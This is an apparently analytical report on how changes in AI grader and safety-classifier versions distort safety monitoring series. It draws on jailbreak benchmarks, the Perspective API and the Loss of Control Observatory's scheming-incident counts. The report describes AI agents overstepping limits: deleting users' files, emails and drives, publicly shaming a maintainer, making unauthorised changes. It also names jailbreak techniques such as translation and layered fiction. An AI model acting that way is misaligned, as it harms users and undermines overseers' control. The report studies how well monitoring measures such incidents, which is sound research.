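Operators select a hosted grader by an identifier, which can be pinned to one version or can be an alias for whichever version the provider currently offers. Sunkavalli found that several of the identifiers in the essay study were aliases, and regraded 12 essays at intervals to check whether the models behind them had changed. Published test results can also leave the model version unclear. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a safety document from 2025, notes that its comparison figures for models already in service come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures published at launch.

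Pinning avoids planned upgrades only while the provider keeps the old version available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as "legacy" after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it started on the English ones. All 12 test requests to the model were then refused. A monitoring project that depended on it would have had to change graders immediately and could not have labeled the same items with both. Guo, by contrast, could still use all five Opus versions in November 2026, nine months after the release of the oldest. Operators can use dual grading only while both versions are available.

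Pinning a hosted model's identifier also guarantees less than downloading the model. Zhang and Yang point out that the weights behind a hosted snapshot are not frozen as their open-weight files were, so they treat their GPT and DeepSeek results as descriptive. The software between the operator and the model can change too. Many providers offer a client, a program that sends requests to the model and may add its own instructions. When Guo replaced the standard instructions of Anthropic's client with a single line, Opus 4.6's accept share fell from 82 to 57 percent, but every Opus 5.5 rating stayed the same.

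In *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), an automatic update probably changed a grader's labels. The project tested whether compressed language models endorse stereotypes more often, and used Gemini and Claude as graders. In November 2026, both regraded 150 answers a day after first labelling them. Gemini removed 24 of its 75 "endorse" labels and added none, while Claude removed none and added seven. Ferrara had changed nothing, but Gemini's command-line client had updated itself in the meantime and was now adding about 520 tokens before the grading prompt.

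The 24 withdrawn labels probably reflect a real shift, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Endorsements made up half of the regraded sample but only about a fifth of all the answers, so random variation between runs would by itself remove about four endorsements for every one it added. At that ratio, the chance that all 24 changes would be removals is 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5 percent. The cause of the shift is less certain, and its effect varied between sets of answers. On later regrading, Gemini's endorsement rate fell from 12.5 to 8.5 percent for one set but rose from 18.9 to 20.4 percent for another.

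The shift was large enough to create a false finding. Ferrara first compared a moderately compressed version of the Qwen model with the original and found that the endorsement rate in Gemini's labels differed by only 0.4 points. Ferrara later regenerated the compressed model's answers and graded them with the updated Gemini client, but kept the old labels for the original model. Compression now appeared to reduce endorsements by 7 points, while Claude's labels showed almost no change. In response, Ferrara made Claude the main grader, turned off automatic updates to the Gemini client, and regraded samples on a single day wherever a comparison depended on labels from before and after the update.

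## Are fine-tuned classifiers steadier than prompted graders?

A fine-tuned classifier usually varies less from run to run than a prompted grader, because most classifiers answer without writing out reasoning first. An operator who keeps the classifier's weights on its own machines can also leave it unchanged for years. Neither advantage comes from fine-tuning itself, so a prompted open-weight model can offer both, and a classifier on a company's server can change overnight. Tests against human labels have given mixed results on which kind is more accurate.

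### One score and a threshold

A classifier reads a transcript once and produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, which software compares with a threshold to get a label. Many safety classifiers are language models that answer "yes" or "no", and the score can be the probability of "yes". Nothing in this process is random, so the same weights give a transcript the same score every time, apart from small batch effects. The label can flip only if the score is almost exactly at the threshold. A prompted grader that writes out its reasoning can reach a different label on a second run if its reasoning differs.

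No published test seems to have rerun both kinds of grader on the same safety transcripts, so the difference has to be estimated from separate studies. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compressed the weights of a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to four bits each, which disturbs the scores far more than rounding on a busy server does. The compressed copy still gave the stored label on 98.7 percent of items. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a prompted grader to check whether pieces of reasoning had false premises and whether their conclusions followed. In a rerun on 200 items, only 81.5 percent received the same label. That was not a safety task, and the earlier test of 12 models at temperature 0 showed that prompted graders can do much better.

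Some fine-tuned models can also reason before they answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) tests a safety model on nine custom policies with its reasoning switched on and off. It reports F1, which combines sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct) on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning raised F1 on five policies, lowered it on three and left one unchanged. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 in a game scenario and fell from 0.86 to 0.73 in a film scenario. An operator who turns reasoning off to get steadier labels may therefore gain or lose accuracy, depending on the policy.

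Scores are also more useful than labels when a grader changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations score above a threshold of 0.5 and another 60 score between 0.4 and 0.5. If a new version adds 0.1 to every score, the count rises to 160, and moving the threshold to 0.6 brings it back to 100. An operator who saved only the labels could not make this correction. But if the new version also ranks the conversations differently, no threshold will reproduce the old labels.

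Some classifiers offer a coarser choice of strictness. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Controversial" label for items that one reasonable policy would allow and another would forbid. An operator can count these items as unsafe for a strict series or as safe for a lenient one. Either can work as long as the operator doesn't switch partway through.

### Control over versions

How developers trained a grader and who controls its version are separate matters.

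| | Operator holds the weights | Provider hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | HarmBench classifier | OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective API |
| Prompted grader | Qwen3, gpt-oss | Claude, Gemini, GPT-6 |

An operator who holds the weights can freeze a fine-tuned classifier or a prompted grader, along with its threshold or prompt and the software that runs it, but on a hosted service the provider can change either one. For example, OpenAI's moderation service is a classifier that scores text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm. Its current model dates from September 2024. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced new harm categories and newly calibrated scores, either of which could shift a count. OpenAI now tells developers that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, so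 rules based on the scores may need recalibration.

Developers can request this classifier by a dated name or by one ending in "latest", according to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page. Using the dated name gives the same limited protection as pinning a prompted grader.

Saving a grader's labels is a partial substitute for freezing the grader. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) requested a temperature of 0 from GPT-5-Nano, a hosted model that always runs at 1, then stored the labels and reused them in repeat runs of its experiments. Reusing labels makes an old analysis repeatable, but it doesn't keep next month's labels comparable with last month's.

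### The Perspective API

The best-documented case of drift in a hosted classifier is the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers used it to study online abuse and to measure how often language models produced toxic text.

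Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore old texts. These included RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers ask language models to complete. Perspective scores published in 2020 put 21,744 of the openings above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic". When the same texts were rescored in February 2023, only 11,676 were above it, a fall of 46 percent. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which is far too lopsided to be random variation between runs.

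The retraining also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark that had tested 37 models, scored each model's output only once, when the model was added. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs in April 2023, the measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed the most. Its toxic share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, and it moved from 35th to 23rd place, where 1st is least toxic. The scores of recently added models did not change, so anyone who had compared them with text-curie-001's old score would have mistaken part of the change in Perspective for progress in the newer models.

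HELM had been running for only about six months. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements but warned that it could not report every update. Pozzobon and colleagues advised benchmark operators to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and to rescore all earlier models if the scores of those texts change.

Perspective's scores were also easy to misread. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. It notes that Jigsaw had scaled the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score of 0.7 meant a 70 percent chance of toxicity in that dataset, it would mean only about a 4.5 percent chance on a forum where 2 percent of comments are toxic. Researchers often chose their own thresholds and did not report them, so studies could be hard to compare even when they used the same version.

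Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another service, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective result by rescoring the text. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. A project that moves to another classifier can score the same snippets and compare the results, but only with the versions of Perspective that produced the released scores.

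### Accuracy against human labels

Gao compared both kinds of grader on 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The prompted graders were small open-weight models that answered with one word. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision, sensitivity and accuracy figures.

| Grader | Precision | Sensitivity | Share flagged |
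|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (fine-tuned) | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (prompted) | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (prompted) | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

People labelled about 45 percent of the responses harmful. The classifier came closest to this figure and was the most accurate overall, but the test favoured it because the responses came from the set its developers had used to validate it, and because Gao did not tune the prompts for the other models.

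The classifier wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the harmless responses, compared with about 1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. When harm is rare, false positives make up most of the count, so a grader that misses most harmful responses but flags few harmless ones could give a less distorted trend than one that catches nearly all the harm. The classifier's false positive rate would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, because every response in this set was a reply to a harmful request and many must have looked suspicious.

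A stronger prompted model can agree with human labels about as closely as the HarmBench classifier does. *Regime-Conditional Verification* compared GPT-5-Nano's labels with human safety labels on two datasets. Kappa was 0.838 on 16,422 items from PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.766 on 11,708 items from WildGuardMix. The HarmBench classifier's results in Gao's test correspond to a kappa of about 0.80. The three figures come from different material, so they don't show which grader is better, but they show that not all prompted models have the low sensitivity of Gao's prompted graders.

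### When the policy changes

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the policy itself is never part of the classifier's input. A new policy therefore requires new labels and retraining, whereas the operator of a prompted grader only has to edit the policy text. Because retraining alters the weights, it can also change how the classifier labels items that the new policy treats the same as before.

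OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models combine the two approaches. OpenAI fine-tuned these open-weight models to apply whatever policy the user supplies, and they reason before answering. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under all of them. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives scores of 46.3 percent for the larger safeguard model, 32.5 percent for the general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from, and 43.2 percent for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. The fine-tuning clearly helped on this test. OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

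Independent evidence is less favourable to specialised models. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then compared two safety classifiers with general-purpose models from the same families. Llama Guard 4 learned a fixed set of harm categories, while Shieldstral accepts a policy from the user. The table shows the results on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which people judged 2.7 percent unsafe.

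| Grader | Policy supplied | Share flagged | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (fine-tuned) | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 (fine-tuned) | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 (prompted) | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral (fine-tuned) | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral (prompted) | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

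Llama Guard did better when given the Bluesky policy, but still worse than the general-purpose model with the same policy. The sensitivity estimates are imprecise because fewer than 30 of the posts were unsafe. The differences in false positives are more reliable because they come from more than 950 harmless posts.

*Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.913 on its developers' own test of how well the model adapts to fine-grained policies. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar F1 of 0.91 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84 percent of which were unsafe, but only 0.13 on random posts. A high score on a mostly harmful test set is therefore a poor guide to how a grader will perform on ordinary traffic.

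Editing a prompted grader's policy can also have large side effects. As Majumdar and colleagues gave the models more detailed instructions, 95 to 96 percent of labels stayed the same, but the share of random posts that the models flagged roughly halved. High agreement can hide such a change when flags are rare. The longer instructions brought the models closer to human judgement, but an operator who added them partway through a series would have reported a sharp fall in harmful posts.

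### New kinds of input

Llama Guard probably performed poorly on Bluesky partly because its developers trained it to label chatbot conversations rather than social media posts. Using its own policy, it flagged 15 percent of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. People found nothing unsafe in any of them. Llama 4, using Bluesky's policy, flagged 2 percent.

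Classifiers also become outdated as the material they classify changes. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, an information sheet about its September 2024 moderation model. It reports accuracy tests from the model's release date and notes that they do not cover newer datasets or models. A frozen classifier may miss slurs and coded language that appeared after its training. Hartmann and colleagues accept this as a good reason for retraining Perspective, but object that Jigsaw did so without version numbers or a record of changes.

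Unfamiliar material causes particular trouble in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the grader judges the jailbreak successful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaks on three chatbots, with 50 requests each. They judged the responses by keyword matching, with a fine-tuned classifier, and with a version of Qwen3 given a written rubric. Keyword matching counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

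| Jailbreak | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Prompted grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Asking for a layered science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Many of the responses to translated requests that keyword matching counted as successes did not answer the request. For one chatbot, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal phrases. The keyword figure is therefore much too high, but the right figure is unknown because Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual responses. The methods also differed in how they chose among several responses to the same request, so the gaps are not due to the graders alone.

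Even so, the two model-based graders could produce opposite trends. If attackers switched entirely from translation to stories, the success rate measured with the classifier would fall from 62.7 percent to zero, while the rate measured with the prompted grader would rise from 2.7 to 37.3 percent.

Two fine-tuned classifiers can disagree in a similar way. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran the HarmBench classifier and a smaller one from StrongREJECT, another safety benchmark, on 5,269,564 responses from 25 chatbots under ten kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's classifier defines success more strictly and consistently gave lower success rates, but the gap varied, even among four chatbots built from the same Mistral 7B model. Discrepancies reached 25 percent for particular attacks and 24 percent across chatbots. If a company replaced one of these chatbots with another, the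 measured change in its attack success rate could therefore depend on which classifier it used, even if it kept that classifier frozen.

Prompted graders disagree with one another too. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), graders based on Qwen, Llama and Gemma decided whether chatbots had refused or complied, and all three gave the same label on only 22.4 percent of items. For some chatbots, a safety patch appeared to help or to harm depending on which grader was used.

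An uneven bias like this can create a difference where people see almost none. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two chatbots, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. According to an automated grader, o1 resisted about 87.5 percent of the requests and Claude 78.9 percent, a highly significant gap (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers found rates of 92 and 90 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The automated grader had underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

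### Which grader suits which series

For a long series with a fixed definition, a fine-tuned classifier with downloaded weights is usually the better choice if the operator has enough labelled examples to train and test it. It takes little enough compute to run on every item, and the operator can save the scores in case the threshold has to change later. It still needs fresh human labels from time to time, especially after an update to the monitored chatbot. An operator without enough labelled examples can instead freeze a prompted open-weight model and have it answer in one word, after checking that one-word answers don't make it less accurate.

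A prompted grader suits a definition that is still changing. When the policy changes, the operator can regrade saved transcripts under the new text and publish a revision of the whole series instead of leaving a break in it. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss-safeguard makes this cleaner because the operator can keep the weights fixed while changing the policy.

Regrading a large archive this way can be expensive. OpenAI limits the cost in areas such as self-harm by using small classifiers to select relevant content, which a reasoning model then checks against the policy. A monitoring project that copies this design also has to freeze or track the small classifiers, because retraining one changes which items reach the reasoning model and can change the count even if that model stays the same.

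## How much of the reported rise in loss-of-control incidents could come from the grader?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory counts cases in which AI systems appear to deceive or disobey the people using them, and a prompted AI grader decides which cases qualify. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's method and first five months of data. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last.

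The reported rise is far too large to be due to chance, and a single version of the grader probably scored every month. But the posts changed over the period, and the published checks are too small to show whether the grader made more mistakes on newer posts.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. They can therefore count an agent that deletes files against its user's instructions, even if it hides nothing.

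The researchers collected posts from the social network X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a term suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model screened the posts, with instructions to rate doubtful posts higher to avoid missing relevant ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Finally, the researchers removed experiments and merged posts about the same event.

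| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot for which a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than mundane ones. That score is still possible when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. The grader's instructions are to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

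No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer by name.

### Chance and the volume of posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the incident count with two broader series from X. The first and last months in the table are both 32 days long.

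| Series | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents occur independently, the 95 percent interval for the 4.9-fold rise is about 3.8 to 6.4. The daily counts had about 1.8 times the variance expected of independent events. Accounting for this widens the interval to about 3.4 to 7.0, still well above 1, which would mean no rise. The interval also covers run noise, provided the grader's random errors on different posts are independent.

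Growth in the number of screened posts accounts for a factor of 1.7. The remaining factor of 2.9 comes from a rise in the share of those posts that became incidents, from 0.21 to 0.60 percent. A regression also found that post volume explains only part of the rise. The daily count grew by about 47 percent a month, and by about 27 percent a month after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post.

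Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that general growth in discussion of AI does not explain the increase. Their tests support that conclusion but treat every label as correct. If the grader had started flagging more harmless posts in January, the same tests would have produced equally small p-values.

### Did one grader score every month?

After testing nine models, the researchers chose to score each post once with Opus 4.6. The tests included GPT-5.4, which they list as a March 2026 release, so they could not have finished testing before the last month of the series. Opus 4.6 must therefore have scored the October posts months after users published them. The paper does not explicitly state that Opus 4.6 scored all 183,420 posts, but its dates and its description of the method both suggest that it did. A change of version in the main grader is therefore very unlikely to have caused the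 rise.

The screening model is harder to rule out as a source of the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not name it or say whether it screened the posts as they arrived or all at once. They also report only a five-month total for collected posts, so nobody outside the project can check whether the share passing the screen changed.

If the screening model became more lenient, the extra posts it let through would mostly be ones that Opus 4.6 then rejected. This would increase the number of posts that passed screening and make the rise in the incident share look smaller than it was. If the model instead became better at recognising real cases, the incident count would rise. For example, if it had passed 60 percent of credible cases in October and 90 percent in March, the count would have grown by half with no change in what people posted. The validation tests covered only the scoring stage,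 so they provide no evidence on either possibility.

The search terms could have had a similar effect. They include "openclaw", the name of an agent framework that appeared in November 2025. If the researchers added terms along the way instead of applying one final list to all five months, the search was wider in the later months.

### What 52 posts can establish

To validate the scoring, two expert reviewers scored 52 posts. The researchers had picked some posts as examples of each behaviour and others that matched the search terms but showed nothing relevant. Each of the nine models scored every post three times, and the researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa.

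The two reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70. Of the nine models, Opus 4.6 agreed most with the reviewers' consensus score, at a kappa of 0.77, and averaging the scores of two different models did not improve on that. Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent with itself, scoring 0.98, while the lowest model scored 0.81.

Opus 4.6 agreed with the reviewers' consensus about as well as another expert would have. The paper describes its kappa of 0.77 as exceeding human agreement, but the human figure measures how well two individual reviewers agreed with each other. The consensus was usually the average of their scores, which contains less random error than one person's score. A third reviewer, as reliable as the first two, would be expected to reach a kappa of about 0.76 with that average. The 0.77 may also slightly overstate Opus 4.6's performance, since the researchers picked the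 best of nine models using the same 52 posts.

A self-consistency of 0.98 also allows some scores near the threshold to change between runs. The paper does not give the standard deviation of the scores in the test, but if it were 2.5 points, a kappa of 0.98 would be compatible with a quarter of the posts changing by one point. Such changes could decide whether a particular post counts, but they would occur in every month and could not by themselves produce a fivefold rise.

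The validation is much too small to measure the false-positive rate. Even if all 52 posts had been harmless and the grader had flagged none of them, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit is far above the share of screened posts that the grader counted as incidents in the real series, which was well under 1 percent. The validation also gives one result for the whole period, so it cannot show whether accuracy changed between October and March.

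### How large a change would be needed

If the incident share had stayed at its first-month level, the last month's 53,449 screened posts would have produced about 112 incidents. The observatory counted 319, or 207 more. Any one of the changes in the table would be enough to produce that difference.

| Change between the first and last months | Size needed |
|---|---|
| The grader flags more harmless posts | False-positive rate up by about 0.4 percentage points |
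| The grader misses fewer real cases | Sensitivity up from at most 35% to 100% |
| The grader gives every post a higher score | About 0.8 points on the scale of 0 to 9 |

The first two rows follow from the flagged-rate formula. The rise in sensitivity looks implausible for a fixed grader, because Opus 4.6 would have had to miss about two-thirds of credible cases in October and none in March. The rise in false positives is so small that it would hardly change overall accuracy.

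The third row depends on how the scores are distributed. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A grader one point stricter would have left 182 incidents, cutting the total by a factor of 3.8. The growth to be explained is a factor of 2.9, so a change of somewhat less than one point would be enough to produce it, assuming the number of incidents falls smoothly between whole-number scores.

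Replacing a grader can change scores by that much. A shift of 0.8 points is about 9 percent of the observatory's scale, and two of the five version changes in Sunkavalli's essay study caused larger shifts than that. Essay grades are a poor guide to how a model would score posts about AI agents, but these shifts show why it matters that one version apparently scored all five months.

If the grader consistently scored incidents one point too high, this would distort the total far more than the trend. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 to correct for this would cut the total by 74 percent, but the growth rate would stay the same if the mix of scores was similar each month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not give the monthly numbers for each score. According to the scoring prompt, scores of 7 to 9 should be a reliable indicator of trends, but the published trend includes scores of 5 and above,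 and only 30 incidents scored 7 or more.

Monthly counts at each score would be a useful check. If the grader had begun to mistake more ordinary errors for scheming, most of the extra incidents would probably score 5, and counts at 6 or above would have grown more slowly. A similar rise at every score would count against that explanation, but the grader could still have shifted its scores upward in general, which would move posts from 5 to 6 as well.

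Reading the flagged posts would be a more direct test. If all 207 extra incidents were false positives, at least 65 percent of the last month's incidents would be false. Two people who read a random 50 of them, without knowing the month, should then reject 32 or more. Estimating the false-positive rate from unflagged material would take far more work, because distinguishing 0.2 from 0.6 percent would require roughly 4,000 harmless posts from each month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did read many incidents, but they concentrated on high scores, behaviours of special interest and events with several posts, and they do not report what share of the flags was wrong. The reviewers' kappa of 0.70 suggests that people would also disagree about some of the posts that score 5.

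All these calculations ignore deduplication: they apply error rates to posts, but the published count is of incidents. Deduplication reduced 895 posts to 698 incidents, but more than half of that reduction came from one event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, that accounted for 112 posts. The other 783 posts yielded 697 incidents, so a false flag would usually add about one incident to the count.

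The merging step also depends on the grader, because the software compares the summaries the grader writes for each post. It merges groups of posts that name the same product and kind of action within 60 days if their summaries are similar enough. If Claude deleted two people's files in the same week, the software could therefore count both cases as one incident. Such mistakes are more likely in busy months, which would make the true rise larger than the published one. The published count probably also includes some incidents more than once. The researchers split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, although they describe one as a later report of a deleted database already on the list and another as a follow-up to a deleted codebase.

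### A fixed grader and new kinds of post

Between November 2025 and March 2026, developers released OpenClaw and several new models for coding and other agentic work. Posts about AI probably shifted from chatbots that give strange answers to agents that delete files or change settings. If the grader is more likely to mistake an ordinary error for misalignment when a post is about an agent, this shift alone would raise its overall false-positive rate.

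In a hypothetical example, the grader wrongly flags 0.1 percent of posts about chatbots and 1 percent of posts about agents. If posts about agents grew from 10 to 50 percent of the screened posts, the share wrongly flagged would rise from 0.19 to 0.55 percent, close to the observed rise from 0.21 to 0.60 percent. The real error rates are unknown, and the example shows only that the difference in error rates needed to produce such a rise is not extreme.

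We have good reason to expect graders to make mistakes on posts about agents. In one incident, a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted the entire contents of the user's D: drive. A screenshot can show that the drive is empty, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the tool misunderstood the request or pursued a goal of its own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call making this distinction perhaps the most fundamental challenge in interpreting their data. They accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming does.

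The rubric scores the quality of the evidence as well as the behaviour, so the same act might score 3 in a cropped screenshot and 6 in a full transcript. If users learned to post fuller evidence, the grader's sensitivity would rise because the posts had changed, and more real cases would cross the threshold without any increase in misbehaviour.

The observatory could test some of these possibilities with data it already has. For every post, the grader records the AI model, the company, the type of evidence and whether the post shows misalignment or covertness. Plotting the incident share separately for agents and chatbots would show whether it rose within each group or only because agents became a larger part of the total.

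Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the rise: more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to scheme and changes in what people report. They say their method cannot reliably track changes in the tendency to scheme, and they do not consider a change in the grader's error rate. Their comparison series account for the general volume of posts, but neither measures how many people use agents or how much work they delegate.

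Growth in the use of agents probably explains more of the rise than grader error does. Many of the published examples involve deleted databases, stolen permissions or unauthorised changes to live software, which a chatbot without access to such systems could not have caused. An increase in these reports would be real even if each agent misbehaved no more often than before. However, the examples are not a random sample of the 698 incidents, so they do not show how many of the borderline cases were genuine.

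### The jump in July 2026

The observatory has continued to publish counts since the paper. Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67 percent from an implied 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by August. If incidents are independent, the 95 percent interval for the July rise is about 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold, so chance is again a poor explanation.

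The daily rate in July was almost the same as in the last month the paper covers, although The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) presents July as a record. The table compares the available periods. The figures in its second and fourth rows are calculated from the totals.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
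| November 13, 2025 to February 8, 2026 | 314 | 3.6 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| March 13 to May 31, 2026 | At most 502 | At most 6.3 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

July could still be the highest calendar month, because the 319 incidents were spread over parts of February and March. But if the observatory counted the same way throughout, the rate of incidents fell substantially after early March and then returned to its previous level. That would not fit a steady increase in AI systems' tendency to scheme.

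The spring figure is uncertain because it depends on the assumption that the total of 1,664 includes the paper's 698 incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone. If that is right, the total excludes the incidents from 2025, and there were more incidents in the spring than the table shows. The comparison between June, July and the paper's last month does not depend on this total.

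News coverage of the July figure does not identify the grader. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) says the observatory relies on user reports from X but gives no model, prompt or threshold. The argument that a single grader scored the first five months depends on the researchers having scored those posts retrospectively. It does not apply to a series that gains new posts every month, because an operator may score each batch as it arrives.

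Anthropic released several newer versions of Opus during 2026, and Guo found that they rated conference papers very differently from Opus 4.6. There is no evidence that the observatory changed its grader between June and July, and it is hard to predict whether a change would have raised or lowered its scores. But if the scores are still distributed as they were in the paper, raising every score by about half a point would nearly double the count, which would be enough to produce the reported rise. The centre could rule this out by stating which model and prompt it used each month, or by regrading June's posts with July's settings.

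The centre warns that the count depends on how widely people use AI tools, how active users are and how willing they are to report problems, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Darth Sahara also reports that a larger share of recent incidents had serious consequences.

If serious cases made up a growing share of incidents, that would be some evidence that the rise is not just borderline false positives, which would normally make the average incident less serious. It would be weaker evidence against a general change in the grader, because the published method uses the same model to assign both the scheming score and a separate harm score, and a new version could raise both at once. The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the observatory still measures harm that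 way.

The July figure has since become an entry in another incident monitor. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) classifies the news of the rise as an AI incident, with an AI-generated explanation that the harms are "direct and significant". The rise in the observatory's total therefore added one incident to the OECD monitor's count.

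## What happens to incident databases and refusal audits when the labelling model changes?

The Loss of Control Observatory apparently scored its first five months of posts with a single grader, but other public monitors have changed graders partway through a series. Readers can sometimes detect the change from the published totals, even if the operator has not marked the date.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

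The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts the reports in the AI Incident Database by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It also classifies each incident as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, based on the EU AI Act.

In April 2025, the tool sent each incident to the latest version of Claude Sonnet. Spot-checks by Mylius, its developer, suggested that about 20 percent of its severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's. By June 2026 the tool was using Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025, so its grader has changed at least once. If the operators labelled new incidents as they arrived without relabelling older ones, part of any change in the labels during 2025 could come from the newer model.

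The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of possible replacements. Two expert reviewers independently classified 10 incidents, then resolved their disagreements to produce consensus labels. Sonnet 4 and seven other models each classified the same incidents three times. The average rate at which a model repeated its own classifications ranged from 69 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

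The models did worst on the EU risk levels. Four of the eight (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had a negative quadratic weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. An operator who always used the latest Sonnet would at some point have switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

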